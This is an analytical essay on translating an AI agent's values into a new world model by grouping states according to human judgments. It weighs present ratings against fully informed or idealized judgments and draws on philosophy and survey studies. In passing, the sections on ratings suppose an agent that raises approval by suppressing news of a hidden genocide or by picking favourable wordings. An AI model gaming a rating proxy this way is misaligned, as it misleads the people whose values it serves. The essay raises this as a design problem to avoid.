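# Actual and idealized human judgments as the target when values are carried into a new world model

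## Translating values between world models by predicting a judgment

An ontological crisis occurs when an agent replaces its description of the world while its goals still refer to the old one. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) described this problem for artificial agents that have a world model and a utility function. The world model, which much of the literature calls the agent's ontology, is the set of states and variables the agent uses to describe and predict the world. The utility function gives each state a number for how good it is. Because the function covers only the states of the old model, an agent that adopts a better model with different states cannot rank its plans until somebody supplies a translation.

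De Blanc's example is an agent taught classical physics whose goal is to keep a region at a certain temperature. Its old model expresses temperature through the movement of atoms, but a quantum model may contain no variable for atoms at all. The problem can arise even when the goal is precise. The LessWrong entry *ontology identification* uses the goal of making as much diamond as possible, where diamond means carbon atoms each covalently bound to four other carbon atoms, and the agent's representation of carbon atoms may still change over time. *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) gives a more everyday example, a function that equals 1 when John Smith is healthy and 0 otherwise. The agent must find John Smith and his health among the variables of a model it has learned itself, and it may be that no variable fits.

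De Blanc rejects defining utility on the agent's sensor input alone, even though this would avoid the crisis because the input remains defined under any model. He does so because the people who build an agent care about what it does to its surroundings, and a reward signal is only a proxy for that, which the agent may learn to manipulate.

### Matching the predictions of two models

De Blanc's own method uses a stochastic map φ that assigns each new state x a probability distribution over old states. The utility of x is the average of the old utilities, weighted by that distribution.

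Both models in his construction are finite. At each step the agent acts, the model enters a hidden state with probabilities that depend on the action and the previous state, and the hidden state produces a sensor reading. A transition matrix Tᵃ for each action a, together with a matrix A of sensor probabilities, therefore describes a model completely. De Blanc adds a second map ψ from old states to new ones (he writes it φ⁻¹, though it need not be a true inverse) and chooses the pair so that each model can stand in for the other. To predict the effect of an action in the new model, one can translate the new state into the old model with φ, apply the old transition, and translate the result back with ψ. The answer should lie close to what the new model predicts directly. The same should hold in the other direction, and the two models should agree about sensor readings. With the sensor terms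 as his prose describes them, φ and ψ minimize

Σₐ D(T₁ᵃ ‖ ψT₀ᵃφ) + D(A₁ ‖ A₀φ) + Σₐ D(T₀ᵃ ‖ φT₁ᵃψ) + D(A₀ ‖ A₁ψ)

where the subscripts 0 and 1 mark the old and the new model, and D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how badly one probability distribution approximates another, summed over the columns of the matrices.

He tried the method on a corridor. The agent believes the corridor has four locations, then learns it has five. It can move left or right and see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither, and its goal is to be at the right end. A simple hill-climbing search found several local optima. The best result of ten runs mapped each end to the matching end, the second new location to the second old one, and the fourth new location to the third old one. It split the middle location almost evenly between the second and third old ones. The translated utility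 is 1 at the right end and 0 everywhere else, as most people would expect.

The right end is an easy case because the sensors distinguish it from the other locations. If the goal had instead been the third of the four old locations, de Blanc's φ would give the five new locations utilities of 0, 0, 0.496, 1 and 0. Whoever set that goal may have wanted the agent two steps from the left wall, or one step from the right wall. These were the same place in the old corridor, but in the new one they are the third and fourth locations. The fourth gets the higher utility for reasons unrelated to either wish.

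This happens because the utility function does not appear in the formula. De Blanc requires φ to depend only on the structure of the two models, not on the labels of their states, so the goal cannot influence the map. Suppose the old model has two rooms that are identical with respect to the agent's actions and sensors, and the old utility is 1 for one room and 0 for the other. If we swap the rooms in φ and make the matching swap in ψ, every term keeps its value, so the right translation and the reversed one score the same. Kori and Russo (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models*, give a similar case in which a robot is at a table with a red and a blue block. Two models can place the blocks in opposite slots and still yield identical predictions and decisions. Kori and Russo count such models as equivalent, which is sensible for prediction. But their definition of equivalence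 allows only changes that preserve the model's relevant meaning, and someone has to specify beforehand what is relevant.

Larger models and freer maps do not help. One way to interpret a neural network is to look for a map under which interventions on the network have the same effects as interventions on a simple algorithm. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under fairly weak assumptions, a sufficiently complex map can match any network to any algorithm. In one experiment, such maps reached 100% accuracy on language models with random weights, which could not do the task. The theorem concerns neural networks and does not carry over directly to de Blanc's small finite models, but it is a reason to be wary of a good match when nothing constrains the map.

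### Letting a judgment draw the lines

The alternative puts a person's judgment into the construction. Call each complete state of the new, more detailed world model a fine state. Choose some judgment Y that somebody could make about a fine state, for instance a verdict of "acceptable" or "unacceptable". This judgment is the target. Two fine states x and x′ go into the same group exactly when the target has the same probability distribution in both:

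P(Y = y, given x) = P(Y = y, given x′) for every possible verdict y.

The groups form a partition of the fine states, meaning that each fine state belongs to exactly one group. The translation keeps a difference between fine states if it changes the probability of some verdict, and discards it otherwise.

In a hypothetical example, an agent monitors patients during surgery. Its old model has two states, "lies still" with utility 1 and "moves" with utility 0. Its new model has four states.

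| Fine state | Condition of the patient | Chance of the verdict "acceptable" |
|---|---|---|
| a | Unconscious under drug A | 0.9 |
| b | Unconscious under drug B | 0.9 |
| c | Awake but paralyzed | 0.1 |
| d | Awake and moving | 0.5 |

If the sensors register only movement, the sensor terms in de Blanc's formula shift a, b and c toward "lies still", and the awake, paralyzed patient gets a utility at or near 1. The target instead gives the cells {a, b}, {c} and {d}.

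The cell's label is a sufficient statistic for the target, meaning that it predicts the target as well as the whole state does. Someone who knows that the patient is in {a, b} expects "acceptable" with probability 0.9, and learning which drug it was doesn't change that probability. The label is also the minimal sufficient statistic, the coarsest summary with this property. Any coarser summary would merge two of the three cells, and because their probabilities differ, some predictions would get worse.

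If the four fine states are equally likely, the full state takes 2 bits to specify and gives about 0.37 bits of information about the verdict. The cell label takes 1.5 bits and gives the same amount of information. Merging c with d shortens the label to 1 bit but reduces the information to about 0.30 bits. The old division into still and moving gives only about 0.01 bits.

This result does not depend on Y being a judgment. Shalizi and Crutchfield (2000), in *Information Bottlenecks, Causal States, and Statistical Relevance Bases*, show for any input and any output that no other partition of the inputs predicts the output better, and that among those that predict it equally well, this one stores the least information. They note that the philosopher Wesley Salmon had already reached the same construction in trying to explain causation. The only evaluative choice is therefore what to predict.

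Partition P refines partition Q when every cell of P lies inside one cell of Q. The three cells above refine both the old division into still {a, b, c} and moving {d} and the division into unconscious {a, b} and awake {c, d}. They form the common refinement of those two divisions, which is the coarsest partition that keeps every distinction made by either. Its cells are the non-empty overlaps between a cell of one division and a cell of the other.

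A partition is value-preserving for a utility function u exactly when no cell contains two states to which u assigns different values. One can then attach to each cell the value its states share and recover u from the labels. If a cell mixed values, any number attached to its label would be wrong for at least one of its states. A utility of 1 for a and b, −1 for c and 0 for d is preserved. But suppose that drug B damages the patient's memory, so that the true value of b is 0.6, and that the people giving the verdict don't know this. The label {a, b} still predicts their verdict perfectly, but the partition no longer preserves value. A partition drawn from a target is therefore value-preserving only if any two states that differ in value also differ in the odds of some judgment.

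The partition determines which differences could matter, but someone still has to assign a utility to each cell. To take the odds of 0.1 and 0.5 as a sign that c is worse than d, we must also assume that a more favorable verdict means a higher value.

Requiring exact equality is also very strict. With real people, hardly any two fine states will have identical odds, so applying the rule literally would leave almost every fine state in its own cell. *Utility-Based Abstraction and Categorization* (Horvitz and Klein, 2013, first presented in 1993) relaxes the corresponding rule for utilities. It merges states as long as the span within a category, the highest utility minus the lowest for a given action, stays under a chosen tolerance. The span measures how much one stands to lose by failing to tell the members apart.

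Their main example is a robot that collects trash in a computer-science department. Its designers weight efficiency at 0.9 and quietness at 0.1, and on that basis they treat classrooms, offices and hallways as one kind of place. After the robot disrupts several classes and meetings, the designers reverse the weights, which groups hallways with stairways, and classrooms with offices and restrooms. Hallways and classrooms are now separate because the utility of beeping for assistance is still 0.80 in a hallway but has fallen from 0.73 to 0.17 in a classroom. The change in values alone changed the categories, since the building and everything the robot could predict about it stayed the same.

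With a tolerance, the partition is no longer unique. If three states have a 0.50, 0.54 and 0.58 chance of "acceptable" and the tolerance is 0.05, the middle state can join either neighbor, but the three cannot all share a cell. Dean, Givan and Leach (2013), in *Model Reduction Techniques for Computing Approximately Optimal Solutions for Markov Decision Processes*, a paper first presented in 1997, find the same ambiguity in a planning problem, and their algorithm makes the choice arbitrarily. The information-bottleneck method, which Shalizi and Crutchfield compare with their own, instead gives up as much as 1/β bits of prediction to save one bit of label. In the surgery example, merging c and d saves half a bit of label and loses about 0.07 bits of prediction, so the method prefers the merged version whenever β is below roughly 6.8. Shalizi and Crutchfield call the value of β an ad hoc choice,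 and in this example it determines whether an agent can tell a paralyzed patient from one who is able to move.

### Translation without a judge

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, ask instead when translation is guaranteed to be possible. They imagine two agents, Alice and Bob, who agree on the probabilities of what they observe but explain it with different latent variables, which are hidden quantities inside a model. A latent is natural over several parts of the environment if the parts are independent once one knows the latent, so that it accounts for everything they have in common, and if one can recover the latent from each part alone. The standard example is the temperature of a gas in equilibrium. Any reasonably large chunk of the gas reveals the temperature, and once one knows it, the detailed state of one chunk gives no further information about a distant chunk.

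If Alice's latent is natural, it is a function of any latent Bob uses that also makes the parts independent. No weaker condition guarantees this. Bob could use either the first or the second part of the environment as his latent, so Alice's must be recoverable from each. The theorems allow for small errors. In a worked example, Wentworth and Lorell take two batches of 1,000 flips of a coin with unknown bias. Knowing the second batch leaves an average of 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the median of the first, from which they conclude that knowing the bias leaves at most about 0.12 bits.

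This approach is better grounded than a numerical search for the best available map, but it applies in fewer cases because natural latents do not always exist. Two parts of the environment have an exact natural latent only if some quantity can be computed from either part with the same result and the parts are independent given that quantity.

Neither condition involves a judge or a utility function, so the conditions guarantee that a latent can be translated, but not that it is relevant to values. The air temperature in the operating room is a good candidate for a natural latent, yet a verdict on the patient may not depend on it at all. Whether the patient is awake matters enormously, but in state c the limbs show no sign of it, so one cannot recover it from each part of the body alone.

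Many of the words people use for what they value may refer to natural latents. Wentworth and Lorell cite how quickly babies learn new words, and the human-readable structure that researchers find in neural networks, as evidence that different minds converge on many of the same concepts. If so, a judge and an agent would share much of their vocabulary, which would make it easier to describe fine states to the judge. Someone would still have to pick out which shared concepts bear on the verdict.

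### Evaluating a state and planning from it

So far, the cell label has only had to predict a verdict on the current state. An agent that plans also needs to know where its actions will lead, and it would save much work if it could reason only about cells.

Suppose drug B wears off sooner than drug A. Over the next ten minutes, a patient under B wakes up paralyzed with probability 0.2, and a patient under A with probability 0.01. The judgment of the present moment is the same in both states, so a and b share a cell. But the label {a, b} is not enough to predict the next label, because the probability of moving to {c} depends on the drug. To make the next label predictable from the current one, the partition must separate a and b, which increases the number of cells from three to four.

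Dean and colleagues give the general procedure. It starts by grouping states by immediate reward, then splits any cell whose members differ, under some action, in their probability of reaching some other cell, until no cell needs splitting. With no tolerance for error, the result is the smallest such refinement of the reward partition, regardless of the order of the splits. They warn that it may have exponentially more states than the compact description from which one started.

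Predicting the next cell is of little use by itself. *Bridging State and History Representations* (Ni, Eysenbach and colleagues, 2024) separates two requirements for a summary of the state: it must predict the expected reward, and it must predict its own next value. A constant summary, which lumps all states into one cell, trivially meets the second requirement. Requiring the summary to predict the reward, or here the judgment, prevents the partition from collapsing in this way. The training objective in *Distractor-Robust Reinforcement Learning via Variational Bisimulation* (2026) also has separate terms for reward and dynamics.

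One might try to get both at once by asking the judge about prospects, so that the verdict on a state accounts for everything likely to follow from it. The verdict would then reflect the difference between the drugs. But a partition by long-run value can still be too coarse to predict its own future, since, as *Universal Decision Learners* (2026) notes, two states may share the same optimal value and have different rewards or transitions. Ni and colleagues prove that a summary that predicts both reward and its own next value also determines the best achievable return from each action, but a summary that determines those returns may not predict both. Asking about prospects also requires the judge to forecast. The target would then mix what the judge values with what the judge believes about anesthetics, and an error in those beliefs would enter the partition as though it were a preference.

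### Whose judgment

The rule for drawing cells works with any target judgment, and different judgments can give different partitions. Present ratings are the evaluations that actual people give now, with the information and time they have. An idealized judgment is the one an actual person would reach with full information and after reflection. Defining it requires an idealization procedure, which is a specified change in the person's information, time, traits or company that turns them into the idealized judge. An ideal observer is a hypothetical judge defined by a theorist's list of traits rather than derived from an actual person.

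## The ratings people give now

Present ratings are the most direct target, but before each verdict has a probability in each fine state, a designer has to decide who rates, what the raters see, on what scale and on what occasion they answer, and which feature of their answers the agent should predict. Written out, the probability of rating y in fine state x is

P(y, given x) = Σ wᵢ · P(d, given x) · P(o) · Pᵢ(y, given d and o)

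where the sum runs over raters i, descriptions d and occasions o. The weight wᵢ fixes how much rater i counts, and setting it is already a value choice, even if every adult gets the same weight. The description d is what the rater sees in place of the state. The occasion o covers anything else that could affect the answer, such as the rater's mood or the question that came just before.

Raters judge descriptions because nobody can inspect a complete fine state. In the surgery example, a rater would see a video, a chart or a paragraph of text, not the position of every molecule in the room. Two states that produce the same descriptions with the same probabilities share a cell, no matter how many people rate them.

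The scale matters too, because a yes-or-no question can merge states that a seven-point scale separates. People who would give two states a 5 and a 7 out of 7 may call both "acceptable". Rating cases side by side instead of separately can also change the result. *Moral preference reversals* reports six studies, with 719 participants in all, on judgments about sacrificing one person to save others. People who rated the cases separately thought it worse to kill one person directly and save many than to kill one indirectly and save a few. People who rated the two cases side by side ranked them the other way round. Both formats put the two acts in different cells, but an agent that took its values from the ratings would rank those cells in opposite orders depending on the format.

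### Averages and distributions

Suppose four people rate three ways of getting a patient through a minor operation. Two of them dread being awake, and the other two dread losing consciousness.

| Fine state | Ratings from the four people | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Awake, with the area numbed | 1, 1, 7, 7 | 4 |
| Lightly sedated | 4, 4, 4, 4 | 4 |
| Unconscious | 7, 7, 1, 1 | 4 |

If the agent has to predict only the average rating, all three states share one cell, so a state that everyone finds middling is treated the same as one that half the raters can't stand. If the target is the whole distribution of ratings, light sedation gets its own cell, but "awake" and "unconscious" still share one because each receives two 1s and two 7s. Only a target that records who gave which rating separates all three, and the agent needs that target to give each patient the treatment they prefer.

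If a state's utility is its average rating, the single cell is value-preserving and the extra distinctions are useless. But an agent that has the distribution can always compute the average, while the distribution can't be recovered once only the average is kept. A designer who averages at the start has therefore already decided that disagreement doesn't matter.

### The case for asking actual people

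A designer can use a survey to check an agent's predictions about present ratings. If the agent predicts that 90% of people will accept a state and only 60% of those surveyed do, the agent's model of the raters is wrong and the designer can correct it. The designer can't use a survey to check predictions about how a perfectly informed person or an ideal observer would judge the state.

This target also requires no theory of what makes a good judge. The designer still has to choose raters and write a questionnaire, but need not specify how much people should know before their opinion counts, how calm they should be, or how long they should think.

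Using the ratings people give now also respects their authority to decide. If people call a plan unacceptable, the agent cannot dismiss their verdict by arguing that they would think otherwise if they knew more. A patient's refusal of a drug stands even if the patient might have accepted it with better information. This argument is strongest when raters know their own situation well, as when patients rate their own pain. It is weaker when someone else writes the description they rate, because that person decides what they see and so shares their authority.

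### People value things they only infer

People can rate only what they are shown, even though they also care about things they never see. Wentworth (2020), in *The Pointers Problem*, gives the example of an AI that shows a person pictures from different possible worlds and asks the person to rank the worlds. Suppose a genocide is taking place in one world, in a country that gets little attention, but not in another. Unless the AI already knows that this difference matters, its pictures probably won't show it, and the person will rank the two worlds about equally despite preferring the one without the genocide. If a few pictures do show mass graves, they probably come from news reports, so when the person ranks those worlds low, the AI may learn only that killings are bad when the news reports them.

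Suppose that 80% of raters accept the peaceful world, 80% accept the world with the hidden genocide, and 10% accept a world where the press reports the genocide. The peaceful world and the world with the hidden genocide then share a cell, so the partition is not value-preserving. An agent can reach the better-rated cell by stopping either the killings or the reporting.

Slight evidence of the hidden genocide barely changes the ratings. If the pictures reveal it 1% of the time, acceptance of that world falls from 80% to 79.3%. The two worlds then get separate cells if worlds must have exactly equal ratings to share one, but a tolerance of one percentage point merges them. Even without a tolerance, the difference between the worlds has almost no value under these ratings. Convincing fakes cause the same problem, because people rate a staged video of a recovering patient the same as a real recovery.

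The example assumes that the person maximizes expected utility within a causal model of the world. Most of the model's variables, such as trees, cars, other people and their happiness, are latent, so the person infers them from sense data. Utility depends on the true values of these variables, but a rating can at best express the utility the person expects given the pictures.

Waiting for more evidence may never close this gap. In a later review of his own post, Wentworth imagines people paying to have names etched on a plaque aboard a spacecraft that will leave the solar system. If somebody removes the plaque just before launch, the people who paid may never find out, though they would certainly mind. Collecting ratings after the event would therefore miss some of what people value.

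Wentworth grants that the AI might instead ask people to rank its possible actions if they were ideal reasoners with accurate models, unlimited computing power and exact knowledge of where each action fits in those models. Real people can't foresee all of an action's effects, and some actions have no place in their models at all, as genetic engineering would have had none in a premodern thinker's. The AI also couldn't learn from watching people's choices how much they value the happiness of people they cannot affect.

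People do not normally rate whole worlds. To choose between two options, a person only needs to work out what difference each one makes. Someone can therefore care about a stranger in Mumbai but leave that stranger out of the calculation when neither option affects them. To rate a whole world, that person would have to add up everything in it that they care about, including the stranger.

People may value things that don't exist. In Wentworth's example, a person values the happiness of ghosts, and a better model of the world may contain nothing for that value to refer to. Present ratings have an odd advantage here, because the person can still react to a description of a world without ghosts. But this target remains usable only because it measures reactions to descriptions, which is also why it misses the genocide.

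One reviewer in the comments considered the question important but not very new. It closely resembles de Blanc's question, with a user and an AI in place of a single agent that changes its model. The reviewer mainly criticizes Wentworth for leaving out learning. The reviewer argues that people do not have one fixed world model, and that the model they start with is better understood as a prior, a set of hypotheses with probabilities.

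The reviewer sketches an alternative that assigns values to the states of a loosely specified basic model. A more detailed model counts as a hypothesis only if it comes with a map from its states to the basic ones that is consistent with how states change and what the agent observes. Each detailed state gets the value of the basic state it maps to. This lets an agent pursue things it cannot observe, without knowing in advance which detailed model is right. The reviewer would have the AI adopt the user's prior and utility function, and expects it to outperform the user because it has other sources of observation and more computing power.

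This is a plausible answer to the worry that a utility function defined in a wrong model must be meaningless. But it does not justify relying on ratings, because it defines a person's values over states of their own model, and a survey of reactions to pictures does not reveal those values. The reviewer also leaves open what such an agent can be sure to learn when two hypotheses predict the same observations, as happens with the genocide that no picture shows.

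### The same question on another day

People sometimes change their answers even when the description stays the same. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler and colleagues (2024) asked the same participants in ten sessions over two weeks which patient should receive the only available kidney, varying only the order of presentation. They counted how often participants changed their answers in two studies, one with simple scenarios and one with more complicated ones.

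Repetition on this scale can show whether each person's answers are stable, which a single survey can't. A 60–40 split on one day could come from people who never change their answer, or from people who each pick the first patient six times out of ten. The pooled distribution is the same in both cases, but a target that records who gave which rating would differ between them. An agent could learn from one session what each person will answer in the next only if people never change their answers.

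In a study with a finer scale, 288 adults, nearly all British, rated six dilemmas in which someone could sacrifice one person to save five. The scale ran from 1 ("definitely should do it") to 7 ("definitely should not do it"). Six to eight days later, the same people rated the same dilemmas, with new names for the characters. On average, 49% gave a dilemma a different rating the second time, and the typical change was nearly two points. For 14%, the rating crossed the midpoint, so they now favored the opposite verdict. The correlation between the first and second ratings averaged 0.66, where 1 would be a perfect match.

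Few of these changes look like considered changes of mind. People who switched between the first two sessions were more likely than others to switch again in a third. People who said they had changed their minds after thinking about or discussing the dilemmas accounted for less than a fifth of the changes. Inattention may explain some of the changes, although the researchers had excluded anyone who failed an attention check. The instability doesn't seem to be specific to dilemmas. *On the Stability of Moral Judgment Over Time* (2020) compared dilemmas with the items of two moral questionnaires and found similar stability on three measures.

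The partition depends on the probability of each rating, which can stay constant while individuals switch back and forth, so noise of this sort does not merge cells by itself. But it does bring the probabilities closer together. Suppose each yes-or-no answer has an independent 7.6% chance of being reversed in every session, which would make answers change between sessions at about the observed rate of 14%. Two states that 90% and 70% of people would otherwise accept are then accepted by 84% and 67%. The gap shrinks from 20 points to 17, so a fixed tolerance merges more pairs of states, and the remaining pairs take more ratings to separate.

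Uneven noise is worse because it can create false distinctions. Across the six dilemmas, the share of reversals ranged from 8% to 20%. People answer less consistently about a state that is harder to judge, so its distribution of answers may differ from that of an equally good state, and the exact rule would then put the two in separate cells. If the target is one person's answers in one session, that person's partition may have changed by the following week.

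### The same case in other words

A framing effect occurs when a morally irrelevant feature of how cases are presented, such as their wording or order, changes people's judgment. Demaree-Cotton (2016), in *Do Framing Effects Make Moral Intuitions Unreliable?*, estimated how often this happens by comparing the share of people who agreed with a judgment under each of two frames. In one experiment, by Haidt and Baron, participants judged a man who lies about a defect in his car to a buyer, who is a stranger in one version and a friend in the other. When the stranger version came first, 88% thought it worse to deceive a friend than a stranger, compared with 66% when the friend version came first. Demaree-Cotton infers a 22% chance that a given participant's judgment depended on the order.

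Across the studies she collected, an average of 80% of judgments would have been the same under the other frame, with individual effects ranging from 60% to 96%. She thinks this is enough to give moral intuitions at least an initial, defeasible justification. She also expects everyday judgments to be steadier, because most of the experiments used strange, difficult cases on which people have no firm opinion. But nobody had yet tested what happens when several frames affect one judgment at once.

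Her 80% is probably too generous. McDonald, Graves and colleagues (2021), in *Valence framing effects on moral judgments*, object that a difference between two groups doesn't show how many individuals would switch. People who would switch in opposite directions cancel out, so the difference gives only a minimum. In the car experiment, the published percentages are consistent with anywhere from 22% to 46% of people changing their judgment with the order. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong, in *Moral framing effects within subjects*, also argue that comparing separate groups cannot settle this, and they tested four types of framing effect by comparing each participant's own answers.

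McDonald and colleagues pooled 109 articles, with 49,564 participants, that tested wordings stressing either gains or losses. The best-known example concerns a disease that would kill 600 people. In the original experiment, 72% favored a program that would save 200 of them, but only 22% favored the same program when told that 400 would die. In experiments where separate groups read the different wordings, the average effect over all scenarios was 0.50 standard deviations. Correcting for weak results that were probably never published reduced it to 0.22. If ratings follow a bell curve, an effect of 0.22 would move a person from the middle of the group to about the 59th percentile, and 0.50 to about the 69th.

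The two reviews cover different material, since nearly half of the effect sizes from separate groups in the later one come from the original disease problem. Demaree-Cotton left that problem out because it asks people to choose a program, not to judge it morally. Its effects are only moderately larger than those of the other scenarios, at 0.55 against 0.46 before the correction. Choosing expert raters would not remove order and framing effects either, since Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015) found no reduction in them even among people with high academic expertise on the issues in question.

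A frame is part of the description, not the state, so states with identical outcomes can end up in different cells of the partition if the descriptions mention lives saved in some states and lives lost in others. A designer can prevent this by assigning the wording at random. In the disease example, every state with that outcome would then have an approval rate of about 47%. Using one wording throughout also works, but the ratings, and possibly the cells, then depend on which wording the designer picked. Either way, somebody has to decide which wordings are equivalent, and critics argue that some supposedly equivalent pairs convey different information. The agent itself should not choose the wording, since in this example it could gain 50 points of approval without changing the outcome.

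A survey could also ask people directly which features of a case matter morally, without asking for a verdict. Andow (2018), in *Are intuitions about moral relevance susceptible to framing effects?*, found that framing did not affect such answers, although a worrying share of participants rejected claims that some philosophers regard as self-evident. These answers may be more useful than verdicts for drawing cells, because someone who would never spot the hidden genocide in a set of pictures would say at once that genocide matters. But the survey can cover only the features that somebody thought to ask about, and a new world model may contain important ones that the raters have no words for.

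## Judgments under full information

A rater who accepts the world with the hidden genocide lacks a fact, and the obvious remedy is to supply it. An idealization procedure can supply facts, or it can change how a person thinks about facts they already have, and the two alter a judgment in different ways. In the formula for present ratings, the rater responds to a description d that stands in for the fine state x. Full information replaces every such description with a complete and accurate account of x:

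P(y, given x) = Σ wᵢ · P(o) · Pᵢ(y, given a full account of x, and o)

Reflection instead changes Pᵢ, the way rater i responds to a given account. For example, someone who decides after long thought that memory matters less than comfort has changed their ranking of outcomes, whereas someone who learns that a drug damages memory has changed their belief about the drug.

When raters have full accounts, two states no longer share a cell merely because they look alike. If raters learn that drug B damages the patient's memory, their acceptance of state b might fall from 0.9 to 0.6 while their acceptance of a stays at 0.9, and the partition would again separate two states that differ in value. Full information can also bring the acceptance rates of two states closer together. People who know about the unreported genocide would presumably reject that world about as often as the one where the press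 reports it, so the agent would gain nothing by silencing the press. Fully informed judges would also know the odds, so mistaken forecasts would not affect their verdicts on prospects.

In *Subjectivism and Idealization*, Sobel (2009) argues that informed desires count for more than actual ones because information gives people an accurate idea of what an option would be like for them. A woman may long to marry her high-school sweetheart without knowing that the two are incompatible, and someone who has never tasted pineapple may have no wish for it and yet love it. Sobel compares informing people's desires to a careful ice-cream tasting, in which the testers vary the order of the flavors and have people cleanse their palates between them. The testers can do this without having a favorite flavor in mind. Sobel is answering David Enoch, who doubts that anyone who grounds value in desires has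 a reason to idealize them.

### Brandt's therapy and Railton's adviser

Richard Brandt, in *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), defined the good as what a person would desire after a procedure he called cognitive psychotherapy. As Velleman (1988) describes it in *Brandt's Definition of "Good"*, the person draws on the accepted science of the day, publicly accessible evidence and the principles of logic, then pictures the relevant facts vividly and repeatedly. Brandt called this reflection value-free. But picturing facts vividly and repeatedly adds no new ones, so his therapy changes how people respond to information as well as how much they have.

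Shemmer (2011), in *Full Information, Well Being, and Reasonable Desires*, shows how requirements accumulate when we define what is good for people by what they desire. Actual desires aren't enough, because someone may want a strong drug without knowing its long-term effects. So we add full information about the drug, and then about the alternatives. The person must be able to understand the information, and must also have experienced the options, since even someone who knows all about two movies may not know how watching them would feel. Finally, the person must be rational about means and ends. Someone who meets all these requirements may be very different from the actual person. If an uneducated laborer's informed self has learned mathematics and come to love proving theorems, that self's wish to work on a hard problem is weak evidence of what would be good for the laborer.

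Peter Railton's answer, in "Moral Realism" (1986), was to ask what the informed person would want his actual self to want, if he were in that self's situation. The definition quoted in *Can Railton Avoid the Conditional Fallacy?* (2007) gives the informed person, A+, unlimited powers of thought and imagination and full knowledge of the actual person A's constitution, history and circumstances. Zhuang (2025), in *An Objection to Railton's Full-Information Analysis of Non-Moral Value*, retells Railton's example of Lonnie, who feels ill and wants milk. The informed Lonnie knows that clear liquids would help, so he wants the actual Lonnie to want those instead.

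Railton also thinks people can move toward such verdicts by trial and error. If Lonnie happens to drink clear liquids and feels better, he may want them the next time he is ill. So what people do now is some evidence of how they would judge with full information, at least where results come quickly and people can see what caused them.

The adviser form avoids what philosophers call the conditional fallacy, which here means overlooking that people's needs change once they are informed. For example, a patient who knows nothing about anesthesia may badly need to talk with the anesthetist before an operation. With full information, he would neither need nor want the talk. If his good is whatever he would want for himself when fully informed, the talk counts as doing him no good even while he is uninformed and needs it. An adviser can recommend the talk because the adviser is asked what would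 be good for the patient while he is still uninformed.

A designer who uses this target should therefore ask the judge how good state x is for the actual person in x, counting that person's ignorance as part of the state. Otherwise the judge could give the same verdict on a state in which someone explains the operation and a state in which nobody does, and the two would share a cell.

Shemmer objects that the adviser still needs a standard for deciding what to want for someone else. John may want his neighbor to clean their shared path more often, but this reflects John's goals, not the neighbor's good. Likewise, an informed self who wanted leisure for himself and hard work for the actual person would merely have a perverse wish. Requiring the adviser to be benevolent would make the definition of a person's good circular, because benevolence means wanting what is good for the other person.

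The end of Railton's definition suggests a solution. The adviser considers what to want if he were in A's position, so he can be selfish and still give A's interests full weight. Shemmer's example of an informed self who has acquired a taste for fancy wine is then not a problem, because the adviser would expect to have A's cruder palate and wouldn't think the wine worth its price. But it remains unclear which of his own desires the adviser would keep in A's position.

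### Eight people who might be mistaken

Carlsmith (2021), in *On the limits of idealized values*, gives eight examples of people whose present attitudes could be in error.

| Person | Attitude now | What would change it | What the change requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alfred | Wants his new puppy, Doggo, to be happy | Learning that Doggo is a simple robot with no consciousness | A fact |
| Betty | Feels passionate about a cause | Learning that the feeling comes from a desire to impress a friend and fit in | A fact, and a view about which motives count |
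| Cindy | Tries to raise average utility | Learning more about the counterintuitive implications | New implications, and a decision to trust intuition over theory |
| Denny | Is inclined to buy a piano instead of giving $10,000 to save several lives | Imagining those lives more vividly | Vividness |
| Ernesto | Doesn't want to cut off his hand to escape from under a boulder, though he will otherwise die | Stepping back from the situation | Calm |
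| Francene | Prefers New York to San Francisco, San Francisco to Los Angeles, and Los Angeles to New York | Thinking about the money she loses by trading in circles | Giving up one preference |
| Giovanni | Thinks one may buy a suit instead of saving a distant child, but may not let a nearby child drown to save a suit, and sees no relevant difference | Having to give up one of these views | Deciding which view to give up |
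| Harriet | Wants a coworker to suffer, but wishes she didn't | Becoming the person she wants to be | Letting one desire overrule another |

Learning the facts would, by itself, correct only Alfred's judgment. Carlsmith says Alfred's case is basically the only one that is straightforwardly a mistake about means. Alfred takes Doggo to the park to make a conscious animal happy, and the trip doesn't achieve that. His case is also a small ontological crisis, because his old model of the world contains a puppy and his new one contains a robot, though his values stay the same.

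Betty and Cindy learn something, but another person could learn the same thing and carry on as before. Plenty of people join good causes to impress a friend, and some would be amused to realize this and keep volunteering. The other five need no new fact, except perhaps Francene, who may not have noticed her losses. Even then, knowing about the losses wouldn't settle which of her three preferences to drop. Carlsmith supposes that she would rank New York first and Los Angeles last, but other orders would also stop the losses.

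An agent could in principle predict both Alfred's and Betty's informed judgments, so both can serve as targets. There is good reason to treat Alfred's new judgment as a better expression of his old value. Whether the same is true of Betty's depends on whether she is right to disown feelings that began as a wish to fit in.

### Knowing what every life is like

Sobel had earlier attacked full-information accounts himself, in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994). Gwern reconstructs the argument in the LessWrong post *Against utilitarianism*. Its first premise is that the judge must make no mistakes in comparing the lives open to a person. The next is that a judge who has not lived a life can't fully know it, because experience may reveal things one can't learn any other way.

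Anton Tupa, whose thesis Gwern summarizes, replies that a judge can assess a life from facts about it without taking the point of view of the person living it. The reply works well for the pineapple example, because someone who knows for certain that they would love the taste already has a reason to try it.

If the judge must still live every life, they could live them in sequence and remember them all, but then they couldn't experience a sheltered life as someone who has known nothing else would. If they instead forget each life before starting the next, they may reach contradictory verdicts at different times, with no obvious way to combine them. Stephen Campbell proposes comparing lives in pairs and using points to break ties. This produces a ranking, which he accepts will be imprecise.

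Rosati (1995), in *Full Information Accounts of the Good*, focuses on choices that would change the person who makes them. Norlin (1995), in a review of her paper, contrasts choosing between licorice and peach ice cream with choosing between a life of sympathetic attention to others and a life of resolute obtuseness. Eating licorice ice cream doesn't change anyone's tastes, but choosing either life means cultivating or stifling certain sensibilities. To appreciate both lives fully, the judge would have to change character so completely that no stable personality would be left to prefer one of them. Norlin replies that Rosati has shown that such a judge is hard to imagine, not that one is impossible.

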